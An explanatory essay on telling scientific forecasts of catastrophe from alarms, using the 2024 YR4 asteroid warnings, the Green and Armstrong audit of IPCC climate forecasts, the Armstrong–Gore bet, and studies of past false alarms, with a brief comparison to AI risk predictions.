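# Predictions of catastrophe as scientific forecasts, and how to tell a scientific controversy from a political movement

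## What would make a prediction of catastrophe a scientific forecast?

A prediction of catastrophe is a claim that a future event will gravely harm a great many people. Scientists and campaigners have made such claims about famine, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics often reply that these claims are politics, not science. The distinction matters in practice because a government that would evacuate a coast in response to a storm forecast would not do so in response to a slogan. But it is hard to judge the critics' reply without some idea of what a scientific forecast of catastrophe looks like.

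Astronomy supplies an unusually clear example, because almost every step from measurement to public warning is on record. In February 2025, NASA and the European Space Agency estimated a chance of about 3% that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would strike Earth in December 2032. Within a week they had lowered the estimate to almost zero. The asteroid is about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a local area but not a continent.

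### Four ways to speak of one hazard

The following sentences all concern an asteroid strike, and they make quite different claims.

- Forecast: there is a 1.3% probability that 2024 YR4 will hit Earth on 22 December 2032.
- Conditional forecast: if 2024 YR4 hits, blast damage could reach 50 km from the point of impact.
- Scenario: an asteroid of this size explodes over a port city one morning, and the authorities have had a month to prepare.
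- Alarm: 2024 YR4 could destroy a city, and governments must pay for a mission to deflect it now.

A forecast is a statement about a future event, definite enough that observers can later agree whether it came true, and it usually carries a probability. A conditional forecast covers only what happens if a stated condition holds. Climate scientists call this a projection, and the condition is usually a path of future emissions. A scenario describes one possible course of events without a claim that it is the likely one. An alarm is a public warning of serious harm combined with a call for costly action.

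The forecast and the conditional forecast in the list paraphrase *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the first warning from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observers and orbit modellers that the United Nations recommended. The other two sentences are invented. IAWN also issues scenarios, in the form of practice notices about a made-up asteroid, 2024 PDC25, which end with the same official wording on thresholds as its real notices. The risk of confusing the two is real enough that NASA's internal emails about 2024 YR4 included the sentence "This is not an exercise."

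A scenario is not proved wrong if events turn out differently. A conditional forecast cannot be tested if its condition never occurs, which is now the case for the 50 km figure. An alarm combines a forecast, often unstated, with a judgement about what is worth paying for, so someone can accept the 1.3% figure and still think the mission is a waste of money.

### Truth, method and motive

People who argue over a prediction tend to confuse three questions that need separate answers: whether it is true, whether its makers reached it by a sound method, and why they promote it.

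Whether a prediction comes true is a separate question from whether its method was sound. An astrologer who announced in January 2025 that asteroid 2024 YR4 would miss Earth would have been right, but without any grounds for the claim. NASA's analysts had excellent grounds for giving a 3.1% chance of a hit, even though the asteroid will miss. The miss doesn't make their estimate wrong, since it implied about a 97% chance of a miss. A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate, so grading probabilities takes many forecasts and a scoring rule, a formula that grades each forecast once the outcome is known.

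A forecaster's motives are an even weaker guide to whether a forecast is sound. Asteroid offices depend on public money, and a frightening asteroid can help them get it, but this has no effect on the asteroid's path. Good intentions don't make data accurate either. Some observers who rushed to help in January 2025 measured positions against outdated star catalogues, and the analysts discarded their data. Analysts can also forecast a rise in risk while hoping for a fall. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) also reports that on 22 January Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's orbit centre, wrote that the probability of impact might reach 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

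An analyst's motive can affect how much readers should trust a finding. NASA commissioned Borzych's review of NASA's own work, so readers have reason to give slightly less weight to its conclusion that the public messaging was "generally" a success. Motive matters more when outsiders cannot repeat the work. It hardly matters for an orbit calculation, because anyone with the software can recompute the orbit from the published positions.

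### How positions on the sky become a probability

The Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System, a NASA-funded survey, discovered 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth. After that, astronomers mostly collected measurements of its position. For each measurement, an observer photographs the asteroid, compares its position with those of known stars, and reports two angles and a time. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, put the error of many of the January measurements at a tenth of an arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree) or less.

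Analysts then look for the orbit that fits all the positions best. They use least squares, which means that they choose the orbit that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (observed position − predicted position)² ÷ (error of the observation)²

A precise observation therefore counts for more than an imprecise one. Because every observation has some error, many slightly different orbits fit about as well as the best one. The analysts project these orbits forward to 22 December 2032, when the possible positions form a long, thin swath. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit Earth, weighted by how well each one fits the observations.

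For a target that is small compared with the swath, the share is roughly

P ≈ w ÷ (σ√(2π)) × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

where w is the width of the target, d is its distance from the best estimate of the asteroid's position, and σ is the standard error of that estimate. The formula explains the behaviour that puzzled the press most. Take invented round numbers: a target 10,000 km wide that lies 100,000 km from the best estimate. With a standard error of 400,000 km the probability is 1.0%. Better observations halve the error to 200,000 km, and the probability goes up, to 1.8%. At 100,000 km it is 2.4%, at 50,000 km it has dropped to 1.1%, and at 25,000 km it is 0.005%. The asteroid in this example was going to miss all along. The probability rises while the error is larger than the distance to the target, peaks when the two are equal, and then collapses. ESA (2025) gave the same explanation in words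 on the day of the real peak: Earth was filling a larger fraction of a shrinking region.

Real estimates also shift sideways as data come in, so the actual curve was less smooth. Three centres calculated the impact probability separately: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, ESA's coordination centre in Frascati, and NEODyS, another Italian group. Their estimates began near 0.05%. By late January they were 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%, a twofold spread that came from judgements about which observations to trust. All three passed 1% on 27 January. On 18 February they reached 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) calls the 3.1% the highest value the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger.

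A full moon had just prevented telescopes from observing the asteroid for about a week. When the sky darkened, observers with larger telescopes took over, and the next day NASA's estimate of the impact probability had halved to 1.5%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) attributes the drop to observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile. On 24 February the warning network put the probability at 0.004%, about 1 in 26,000.

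The forecasters had expected this to a fair extent and had said so beforehand. Around the middle of January, Davide Farnocchia, an orbit analyst at NASA's centre, simulated future observations and found a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%. It did so in about two weeks, earlier than the late February or early March he had thought likely. On 29 January, with the figure still climbing, ESA (2025) reminded readers that such probabilities often rise before they drop to zero.

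That reminder is correct but easy to misuse, because it does not mean that 3.1% was "really" zero. The early part of the curve could have looked much the same for an asteroid on course to hit. Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* claims that the Torino scale, the 0-to-10 scale astronomers use to rate impact hazards, had "predicted what would happen all along", because its wording for level 3 anticipates a return to zero. But wording that favors the more likely outcome will be right nearly every time, so this is a weak test of the scale.

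The later observations were a stronger test of the method. After the 2025 observing campaign, NASA still estimated a 4.3% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) photographed the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 and found it half a standard error from the position predicted by the 2025 orbit. The method had therefore passed a check almost seven years before the possible impact.

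A reader can also try the formula on their numbers. The 2025 orbit put the asteroid at −269,000 km along the swath, with a standard error of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon only if its position were between −260,500 and −257,870 km, and the formula gives that a probability of 4.2%. The new orbit put the asteroid at −280,610 km with a standard error of 720 km, which is 28 standard errors from the nearest position that would hit the Moon. De Wit and colleagues also rule out an Earth impact for the next hundred years, and in March 2026 IAWN's *2024 YR4* recorded the probability of a lunar impact as zero.

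### The rule for warnings

The warning network and its sister body for space missions had agreed on thresholds years earlier, so no official had to decide whether a 1.3% probability of impact was frightening enough to announce. The network warns when the probability exceeds 1% and the object is larger than about 10 metres. Asteroid 2024 YR4 met both conditions on 27 January. The centres checked one another's data, and on 29 January the network notified the United Nations, the first time it had issued a warning outside an exercise.

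At its steering committee meeting on 4 February, IAWN (2025) also decided that it would issue a further notice only if the impact probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. The probability fell below 1%, and IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) on 24 February.

The rule left some decisions to discretion. The thresholds for planning a deflection mission (an impact within 50 years, a probability above 1%, a size above 50 metres) were arguably met too, but those are guidance, and on 5 February the mission group judged specific recommendations premature. It had time to wait for the spring data. This is why the warning of January 2025 was a forecast and not an alarm in the sense above: it reported a danger without any request for spending. The rule also did not apply to newspapers, and one of them redrew an amateur's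 map of the possible impact zone to include several countries that the original had left out.

### What the case has that others might lack

Four features made the 3.1% estimate a scientific forecast. The forecasters described their method well enough for other centres to repeat it. They stated their uncertainty as a probability, and the differences between centres showed how reliable that probability was. They revised the forecast by a fixed rule, adding new positions to the fit and accepting the result whether or not anyone liked it. Finally, the outcome would be known by a set date, 22 December 2032.

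None of these is enough alone, since even an astrologer can name a date. The stated method also has to deserve trust, as orbital mechanics did after its success with thousands of other objects. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong challenge climate forecasts on the soundness of their method. Revision by rule still involves judgement, as the factor-of-two spread in January shows, but confines it to places where colleagues can find and dispute it.

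The base rate also supported the forecasts. A forecaster estimates how often an event happens from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and that frequency is the base rate. Asteroids of this size hit Earth once every few thousand years, according to Space Daily (2025). According to the network's minutes, an asteroid of this size should reach a 1% impact probability about once in 50 years. If one in a hundred of those hits, there is one impact every 5,000 years, which agrees with the base rate. The two figures may agree only because somebody derived one from the other, but a conflict with the base rate would have been a reason to doubt the forecasts.

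The choice of reference class matters a good deal. One possible class is asteroids that have alarmed astronomers. The most notable before 2024 YR4 was Apophis, whose estimated chance of impact reached 2.7% in 2004, though astronomers soon used older photographs to rule out that impact. Two scares and no impacts give a base rate of zero, but that rate is unreliable, because two forecasts of about 3% should produce no impact about 94 times in 100. The choice of class made little difference for 2024 YR4, because observers had sent in more than 500 measurements of the asteroid itself, and evidence that specific far outweighs any base rate.

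Forecasts of catastrophe from climate change, pandemics and AI each lack different things on this list. For climate, the physical side comes closest to the asteroid case, because it offers conditional forecasts with published equations and stated ranges. Forecasts of the damage from warming are much weaker, since damage depends on how people adapt and on what one counts as a loss, and economists have no agreed method for estimating it. There is also no reference class of industrial civilisations that have warmed their planet. Climate forecasts often can't be checked until the end of the century, and if emissions follow a path that no forecaster specified, the forecasts as stated will never be tested.

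Pandemics have a base rate, since there have been several in the past hundred or so years. But before an outbreak, forecasters have no particular object to track whose future course is fixed by physics, so they can estimate how often pandemics happen but can hardly give a date for the next one. Once an outbreak begins, the World Health Organization decides whether to declare an emergency on the advice of a committee of experts, without a numerical trigger like the network's 1%. A pathogen designed in a laboratory may have no useful reference class.

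Predictions of AI catastrophe lack the most features of a scientific forecast. Some forecasters state a probability and a year, which is more than an alarm offers. But they have no shared equations that a second group could use to recompute the probability, no past AI catastrophes to count, and often no agreed description of the event that would confirm the forecast. They revise their estimates by judgement. When a forecaster moves from 5% to 20% after the release of a new system, there is usually no observation that justifies the new number the way a telescope image can in an asteroid forecast, and nobody can show a colleague who stays at 1% where the arithmetic went wrong.

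## Can an audit of methods separate a forecast from an alarm?

Climate scientists have faced a similar complaint, that their forecasts are only judgement, and the forecasting researchers J. Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green tried to prove it with a checklist. Armstrong, a professor at the Wharton School, had helped to found two journals on forecasting, and Green was his regular co-author. They concluded in *Effects and outcomes of the global warming alarm* (Green and Armstrong, 2010) that the alarm has "more of the character of a political movement than that of a scientific controversy".

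That sentence comes from the abstract of a working paper, which a blog reposted in September 2010. The argument behind it is mostly in two other documents. *Global Warming* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) contains the audit. *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011) added a test of accuracy and presented the whole case to a committee of the US House of Representatives. If the method works, it would be very useful, because it would separate forecasts from alarms before the outcome is known.

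### Three forecasts before any policy

Green and Armstrong hold that before a government acts on climate, it needs scientific forecasts showing that temperatures will rise substantially without regulation, that the net effect of the rise will be harmful, and that the proposed policy will do more good than the alternatives, including doing nothing. Armstrong compared these three requirements to the legs of a stool. In the 2007 paper, they wrote that if any one of these lacks a valid forecast, forecasts of the others are "meaningless".

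The list is useful because people who argue about climate often fail to separate its parts. But "meaningless" is too strong, as the asteroid network's 1.3% estimate showed. If nobody can forecast the benefits of a climate policy, the case for the policy is weaker, but the temperature forecast is no better or worse.

The requirement also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to regulate. But leaving emissions unregulated has consequences too, which somebody would have to forecast. Armstrong and colleagues ended their testimony by recommending that the government repeal its climate regulations and stop funding climate research. They based their forecast of how climate regulation would turn out on a comparison with 26 earlier alarms.

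### The audit

The 140 principles come from a handbook that Armstrong edited in 2001, with 39 co-authors and 123 reviewers. Each links a condition to an action, such as forecasting conservatively when uncertainty is high. Researchers arrived at many of them by comparing methods on past data, such as annual sales and electricity demand. Green and Armstrong count 31 as strongly supported by evidence, but others rest on common sense or received wisdom.

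To choose what to audit, Green and Armstrong asked 240 experts which article held the most credible forecasts of global temperature for the rest of the century. Only 51 sent useful answers, and most of these named the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Green and Armstrong then audited the chapter that evaluates climate models. Each of them rated the chapter on each principle from −2 (failure to comply) to +2 (full compliance).

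They judged 127 principles relevant, but the chapter contained too little information to score 38 of them. Of the remaining 89, they rated 60 as clearly violated, 12 as apparently violated and 17 as properly applied. The headline figure of 72 violations, or 81% of the 89, includes the 12 apparent ones. They also found that none of the chapter's 788 references dealt with research on forecasting methods.

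The auditors thought four violations were enough to discredit the forecasts. In their view, the IPCC had not shown that anyone could forecast climate better than by assuming no change, had used complex models where simple ones do better, had relied on how well the models fit past data, and had not tested the models on data the modellers didn't have when they built them.

The audit has obvious weaknesses as a measurement. It had only two raters, who had both helped to develop the audit software, and each spent about an hour on the ratings after reading the chapter. Their initial averages were −1.37 and −1.35, but close agreement between two people who built the tool together is weak evidence of what a third person would find. To their credit, the raters published their ratings and invited others to repeat the audit, though nobody had done so when the paper appeared.

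The count is also a problem because the items overlap. The audit counts violations of "Keep forecasting methods simple" and "Select simple methods unless empirical evidence calls for a more complex approach" separately, and several other items cover whether the forecasters compared one method with another. One real fault in a chapter can therefore be counted half a dozen times. Every item also has the same weight in the total, so a failure to test the client's understanding of the methods counts as much as a failure to test the model.

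The asteroid forecasters would fail some of the same items. One principle forbids using "fit" to develop a model, but orbit analysts rely almost entirely on fit. This works for them because physics determines the shape of the curve. Green and Armstrong also treat uncertainty as a reason to forecast no change, which would be useless for predicting where an asteroid will be in seven years.

They cite a comparison from climate research in which a simple statistical model beat eleven complex ones at predicting El Niño over the following three months. This is evidence about El Niño forecasts, but a model can be poor at those and still be good at predicting warming over several decades. A three-month forecast depends heavily on the present state of the ocean, while warming over decades depends mainly on how much greenhouse gas people add.

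Armstrong and colleagues applied the checklist again to two government reports on polar bears and found violations of 85% of the principles they could rate. The raters marked the reports down for a lack of objectivity because their stated aim was "to support" the Fish and Wildlife Service's decision on whether to list the bears as threatened. Yet the IPCC chapter had lost marks for failing to describe the decisions that its forecasts might affect, so a forecaster could reasonably be unsure how to describe a report's purpose.

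The polar bear researchers, led by Steven Amstrup, replied that "every major point" in the critique was "wrong or misleading". Armstrong and colleagues quote this reply, and complain that the researchers withheld data and would not answer questions about their procedures. That complaint is more serious than most of those in the 85%, because outsiders can't check a forecast without its data.

In *Scientific Forecasts, Not Scenarios, For Climate Policy*, Armstrong asks whether a passenger would board a plane after hearing that the pilot had violated 80% of the pre-flight safety checklist. Most people wouldn't. But that checklist was written for aircraft, and a passenger could also ask whether the pilot's earlier flights had landed safely.

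### Are climate models opinions in mathematical form?

The audit rests on a larger claim, that a climate model only expresses what its makers already believe. Green and Armstrong argue that models containing only the laws of physics would all give the same answer, and that climate models don't. Eight years later, *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) repeats the claim, describing modellers as people who write code to represent scientists' judgements. Armstrong's research had persuaded him that expert judgement is worthless for complex and uncertain questions. He also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected over 82,000 forecasts from 284 commentators on politics and economics and found them hardly better than those of non-experts.

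This is partly true, because modellers can't calculate every cloud, so they represent clouds with simplified formulas and choose some of the numbers in them. But the rest of the model consists of physical laws such as the conservation of energy, and Tetlock's commentators had no such laws for predicting elections. Observations can show how much the modellers' judgement distorts the results.

In *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, NASA climate modeller Gavin Schmidt argued that observations had already tested the models. He wrote that the models do not use past temperatures to make their projections, so withholding some of those temperatures, as the auditors proposed, would test nothing. Developers tune the models mainly to the present climate, so other periods are a fair test. Modellers had tried them on the last ice age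 and had forecast the effects of the Pinatubo eruption.

Schmidt's other criticisms are of mixed quality. He complained that the auditors had apparently read only one chapter of the report, which matters if the evidence was in another. He also complained about their choice of journal and allies, which has no bearing on the result. Finally, he parodied their method by scoring them on six principles of his own, and reported an average of −1.66. The six scores he lists average −1.33, but the error doesn't affect the parody's point that anyone can turn a low opinion into a number by choosing which principles to score.

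### The no-change test

As well as using the checklist, Armstrong and colleagues compared the IPCC's forecast with a forecast of no change in temperature, using the British Met Office's global record for 1850–2007. For the no-change forecast, they used one year's temperature as the prediction for each of the next 100 years. For the IPCC's forecast, they added 0.03°C for each year ahead, or 3°C after a century. They then moved the starting year forward by one and repeated the comparison until the record ended.

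For forecasts one to ten years ahead, the errors of the IPCC line were 1.5 times as large as those of the no-change forecast. At 91 to 100 years they were 12.6 times as large. (The testimony gives 305 forecasts at that range, although the procedure it describes would produce 625, so an outsider might have trouble repeating the calculation exactly.)

The figure of 0.03°C a year is a forecast conditional on modern growth in emissions without new policy. But the forecasts behind the 12.6 run for at least 91 years and end by 2007, so they all start by 1916, before most of the rise in carbon dioxide.

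A reader can work out what a climate model would have implied for the first of those centuries. Warming follows the number of times that the carbon dioxide concentration doubles:

warming ≈ 3°C × log₂(final concentration ÷ initial concentration)

The 3°C figure is a common central estimate of the warming from one doubling of carbon dioxide. The concentration rose from about 285 parts per million in 1850 to about 311 in 1950. That is 0.13 of a doubling, which gives just under 0.4°C, and even this is too high for 1950 because the oceans take a long time to warm. The test attributed a forecast of 3°C to the IPCC for that century. Using concentrations of 280 and 315 parts per million instead would raise the estimate only to 0.5°C. For the last full century in the test, from 1907 to 2007, a rise from roughly 300 to 384 parts per million gives 1.1°C.

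Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their defence that carbon dioxide grew exponentially throughout the period, as the IPCC's modellers assumed. That defence is inadequate because the rate of growth also matters. Under the formula above, steady exponential growth produces a steady rise in temperature, but faster growth produces a steeper rise. From 1850 to 1950 the concentration grew by about 0.09% a year, enough for 0.004°C of warming a year. Warming of 0.03°C a year would have required growth of 0.7% a year.

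So the test shows that 3°C a century is a very poor forecast for a century in which carbon dioxide barely rose, but the IPCC did not forecast that rate for such a century. The no-change forecast did so well because carbon dioxide rose so slowly. Its average error at 50 years was only 0.24°C, from which Armstrong and colleagues inferred that even perfect temperature forecasts would do little to help policymakers. That inference holds only if future warming is as slow as past warming.

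### The bet with Al Gore

In 2007 Armstrong also invited Al Gore, the former vice president, to bet on the next ten years of temperatures. Each man would put up $10,000 for the winner's favourite charity. Armstrong forecast that every year would match the 2007 average. He told Econlib (2007), an economics site, that the bet was about "the size of the forecast errors, not about direction". Gore declined, but Armstrong tracked the bet anyway, using the IPCC's warming rate of 0.03°C a year as Gore's forecast.

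Halfway through the bet, Armstrong wrote in *A friendly bet on global warming* that he had been ahead in 40 of the first 60 months. When the bet ended, Fox News reported in *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says* that the no-change forecast had been closer than the IPCC line in more months of 2008–2017, although the IPCC line had been closer in the last two years.

The following table gives a rough rescoring of the bet, using a later version of the satellite record Armstrong used, which covers the lower atmosphere and comes from the University of Alabama in Huntsville. It starts each forecast from the record's 2007 value, about 0.16°C above the reference level, and compares it with the record's averages for the two halves of the bet.

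| Forecast | 2008–2012 (°C) | 2013–2017 (°C) | Average error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.105 |
| 0.3°C a decade (assigned to Gore) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.140 |
| 0.2°C a decade | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.085 |
| Measured | 0.08 | 0.29 | – |

Armstrong's no-change forecast beats the line he assigned to Gore. But Schmidt (2021) points out in *Don't climate bet against the house* that the IPCC's forecasts in 2007 were much closer to 0.2°C a decade, and Armstrong narrowly loses to that line. Neither margin means much, because 2007 was warm compared with the months just after it. If all three lines start 0.1°C lower, the no-change forecast comes last.

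According to Schmidt, the satellite trend from 2007 to 2020 was more than 0.3°C a decade. Temperatures rose at least as fast as the line assigned to Gore, yet Armstrong was still ahead on his monthly tally. The bet was a poor test of the trend because one side could win even if the other side's trend came true. Armstrong had in effect admitted this, since he put his chance of winning at only about 70% but thought he would be nearly certain to win a hundred-year bet.

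Bets on averages over several years are more informative. The climate scientist James Annan bet two Russian scientists $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003. He won clearly, though by 2021 they had not paid.

### How past projections turned out

Armstrong and colleagues told Congress that they could find no comparison of climate forecasts with data that the forecasters did not have at the time. It was fair to ask for one. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that a model's match with past temperatures is not always independent of how its makers tuned it, so they compared each projection only with what happened after it was published.

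Researchers collected 17 projections of global surface temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, and compared each with five temperature records up to 2017 or the projection's final year, if that was earlier. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

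A projection with wide error bars can pass that test too easily, so their skill score is more telling:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection's trend ÷ error of a forecast of no change)

Each projection is scored against a forecast of no change, the comparison Armstrong had demanded. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does worse than the no-change forecast scores below 0. The average score was 0.69, so errors were about a third as large as those of the no-change forecast. The worst projection, from 1971, scored 0.19. All 17 projections beat the no-change forecast over the period when emissions were actually high.

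A projection can go wrong because its physics is wrong or because it assumes the wrong emissions. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen published three scenarios, and the middle one, which he considered most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from overestimating future methane and halocarbons. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming that each model produced for a given amount of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other pollutants. On that measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, including Hansen's middle scenario.

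This correction also exposed a lucky success, which counts against the suspicion that it is a way to excuse failures. A 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell had matched later temperatures very well, with a skill of 0.91, but it failed once corrected for forcing. Mitchell had left out the slow warming of the oceans and every gas except carbon dioxide, and the two mistakes cancelled. The average skill was 0.69 both with and without the correction.

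Schmidt is one of the four authors, so a modeller helped evaluate modellers' projections. The authors published their code and data, which reduces the concern. A bigger problem is that the 17 projections are not all independent, since three come from Hansen's 1988 paper. The authors also left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main count because they judged ten years of data, the same ten years that Armstrong's bet covered, too few for firm conclusions.

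Schmidt reports that 2011–2020 was warmer than the decade before it, which settled several more bets in favour of warming. The record therefore supports the first leg of Armstrong's stool, at least for global temperature over a few decades. It doesn't test the other two legs, and forecasts of crop losses or of the benefits of a carbon tax need their own track records.

### From a low score to a political movement

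A checklist is a good way to find what is missing from a forecast. Green and Armstrong could not tell from the IPCC chapter how the IPCC had handled 38 relevant principles, and a government that relies on a forecast has reason to want that information. An auditor can also notice that nobody has released the data or compared the model with a simple alternative. These findings are useful because someone can then do the missing work, as Hausfather and colleagues did.

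It is much harder to show from a low score that a forecast is wrong. That would require knowing that forecasts with low scores fail more often than forecasts with high ones. By Green and Armstrong's own account, nobody had published a paper based on such an audit before, so the audit had no track record of predicting failure and would not have passed the test that they wanted climate models to pass.

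The audit gives even less support to the claim that the forecast is political. In 2007 the auditors took the violations as evidence that the IPCC's authors "were unaware" of research on forecasting. Scientists often don't know another field's literature, and that isn't evidence of a political motive. By 2011 the auditors called the departures from scientific method "apparently intentional" and cited other grounds, including opinion polls and a remark by the climatologist Stephen Schneider about scary scenarios. This new evidence about intentions did not come from the checklist. A good score would not have ruled out politics either, since a lobby group can pay for a simple, well-documented forecast with proper error bars.

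One item, "Make sure forecasts are independent of politics," addresses politics directly. To justify marking it as violated, Green and Armstrong cite the economist David Henderson's account of how officials with policy aims direct the IPCC. That is the right kind of evidence for a charge of political influence, and readers can check whether Henderson was correct, but the other 71 violations don't strengthen the charge.

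The auditors' position also changed. In 2007 they wrote that recommending a no-change forecast did not mean they believed the climate would stay the same. By 2010 they were telling readers of the *Wall Street Journal* that their model "predicts that global average temperatures will not change". *Scott Armstrong*, a profile on DeSmog, a site that campaigns against climate sceptics, reproduces the passage. Their no-change test fails because it applies a modern rate of warming to the nineteenth century, whatever their opinion on regulation. A critic who used their change of position and their call to end climate funding to describe the audit as part of a political movement too would be making as weak an argument as theirs.

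## How often have past alarms turned out to be false?

Green and Armstrong also argued, independently of their checklist, that if alarms of a certain kind nearly always turn out to be false, a government has some reason to doubt the next one before looking at the details. Arguing from a base rate is reasonable, but somebody has to choose the past cases and decide which were false. Green and Armstrong examined 26 past alarms and found no accurate forecast among them. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who study how governments regulate health and environmental risks, examined 88 alleged false alarms and agreed that four were false.

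### Twenty-six alarms and no accurate forecast

Green and Armstrong call their method structured analogies. The forecaster collects past situations that resemble the present one, codes how each turned out, and derives a forecast from those outcomes by a rule fixed in advance. They searched the literature and asked experts for other cases of widespread alarm over a serious harm that people could avert only at considerable cost. Green (2011) reports in *The Global Warming Alarm* that this produced 71 proposals. Green and Armstrong kept the 26 that met three conditions: the alarm rested on a forecast that human effects on the physical environment would be catastrophic for people, experts, politicians and the media supported it, and it came with calls for strong action.

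The two men then coded the cases. On the accuracy scale that Armstrong and colleagues describe in their testimony to Congress, +1 means an accurate forecast, 0 means no effect or a minor one, and −1 means a forecast that had the direction wrong. No case received +1. Governments intervened in 23 of the 26 cases, and the coders judged that none of these interventions worked and 20 did harm. Green and Armstrong therefore predicted that the alarm over global warming would fade too, after policies had done some damage.

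Many of the 26 deserve a low score, including the 1883 forecast that society would degenerate unless it controlled who had children and the claim that mercury in vaccines causes autism. But the list also includes asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol and brain damage, the health effects of secondhand smoke, and damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, and lead from petrol lowered children's intelligence. Anyone who codes these forecasts as inaccurate needs to explain why, but at the time of the testimony the project had published descriptions of only nine of its cases.

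The one description that appears in the testimony shows how much the result depends on which forecast the coder picks. Titled "DDT and cancer", it says that nobody has found harm to humans from the insecticide, and that millions of people have since died of malaria and similar diseases. It mentions that Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* also raised concerns about other species, but it records the outcome only for people. DDT did thin the eggshells of birds of prey, so a coder who had chosen "DDT and birds" would have recorded an accurate forecast. The verdict on cancer has also become less secure, because the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

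PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), an article about the project, argues that the alarm over mercury in fish was false because forecasters extrapolated from high doses to very low ones without checking for evidence. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't show that low doses are harmless. As evidence that they are, the article points out that children benefit when their mothers eat fish, but fish could be good for them on balance and still be better with less mercury.

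The scale also has no suitable score for a forecast that exaggerates a serious harm. If a scientist predicts 100,000 deaths and 20,000 people die, the forecast was inaccurate, but a score of 0 would group it with alarms about harms that never occurred.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach and checked the two cases he knew something about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, which he had researched. Green and Armstrong gave the radon forecast −1, which on their scale means that radon prevents cancer. Gelman thinks this is a minority view and a poor summary of expert opinion. A commenter called Phil, probably Gelman's co-author Phil Price, would have given +1, because the best studies find extra lung cancer at about the radon level where the government advises people to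 act.

Green and Armstrong also gave −1 to the forecast that electrical wiring causes cancer. Gelman's impression is that wiring has no effect, so the code should be 0. The alarm is false under either code, but the mistake suggests that the coders did not apply their scale very carefully. Gelman also doubted that such alarms are comparable to climate forecasts, which include the flooding of Bangladesh. Radon might cause several thousand cancers a year in the United States, and power lines could at worst have affected a small part of the population.

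Green and Armstrong wrote in their 2010 paper that the findings did not seem to depend on which analogies they included. But if every case has the same code, dropping some of them can't change the result, so this stability isn't evidence that the codes are right. The list of 26 alarms also contains less information than 26 unrelated cases would, since three are about population and famine, two are about the ozone layer and two are about mercury.

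### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms, of which four were false

Hansen and Tickner asked how often governments regulate a danger that isn't there. Their chapter in a European Environment Agency volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, builds on a paper from several years earlier, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched for every case that a critic had called an overreaction, and interviewed experts from industry, think tanks and campaign groups.

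They count a case as a regulatory false positive only if it passes two tests. Regulators must have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence must show with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They take "high confidence" from a scale the IPCC uses, on which it means 67–95%. The 88 cases fall into these groups:

- Real risks (28 cases): a hazard exists and people or ecosystems are exposed to it. With acid rain, for example, a US government programme found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir forests.
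- "The jury is still out" (32 cases): the evidence is uncertain or disputed, as with long-term use of mobile phones.
- Unregulated alarms (11 cases): people raised an alarm but no regulator acted, as with the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.
- Too narrow a definition of risk (7 cases): the critic considered only one of several harms. Nuclear power is in this group, because critics looked at radiation near the plants and ignored waste and cost.
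- Risk-risk trade-offs (6 cases): acting against one danger creates another, as a ban on nitrites in bacon might have caused botulism.
- False positives (4 cases): swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight.

The swine flu alarm had the worst consequences of the four. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19, and according to two theories of the time, epidemics returned on a regular cycle and the next was about due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, with 107 cases and six deaths by mid-December.

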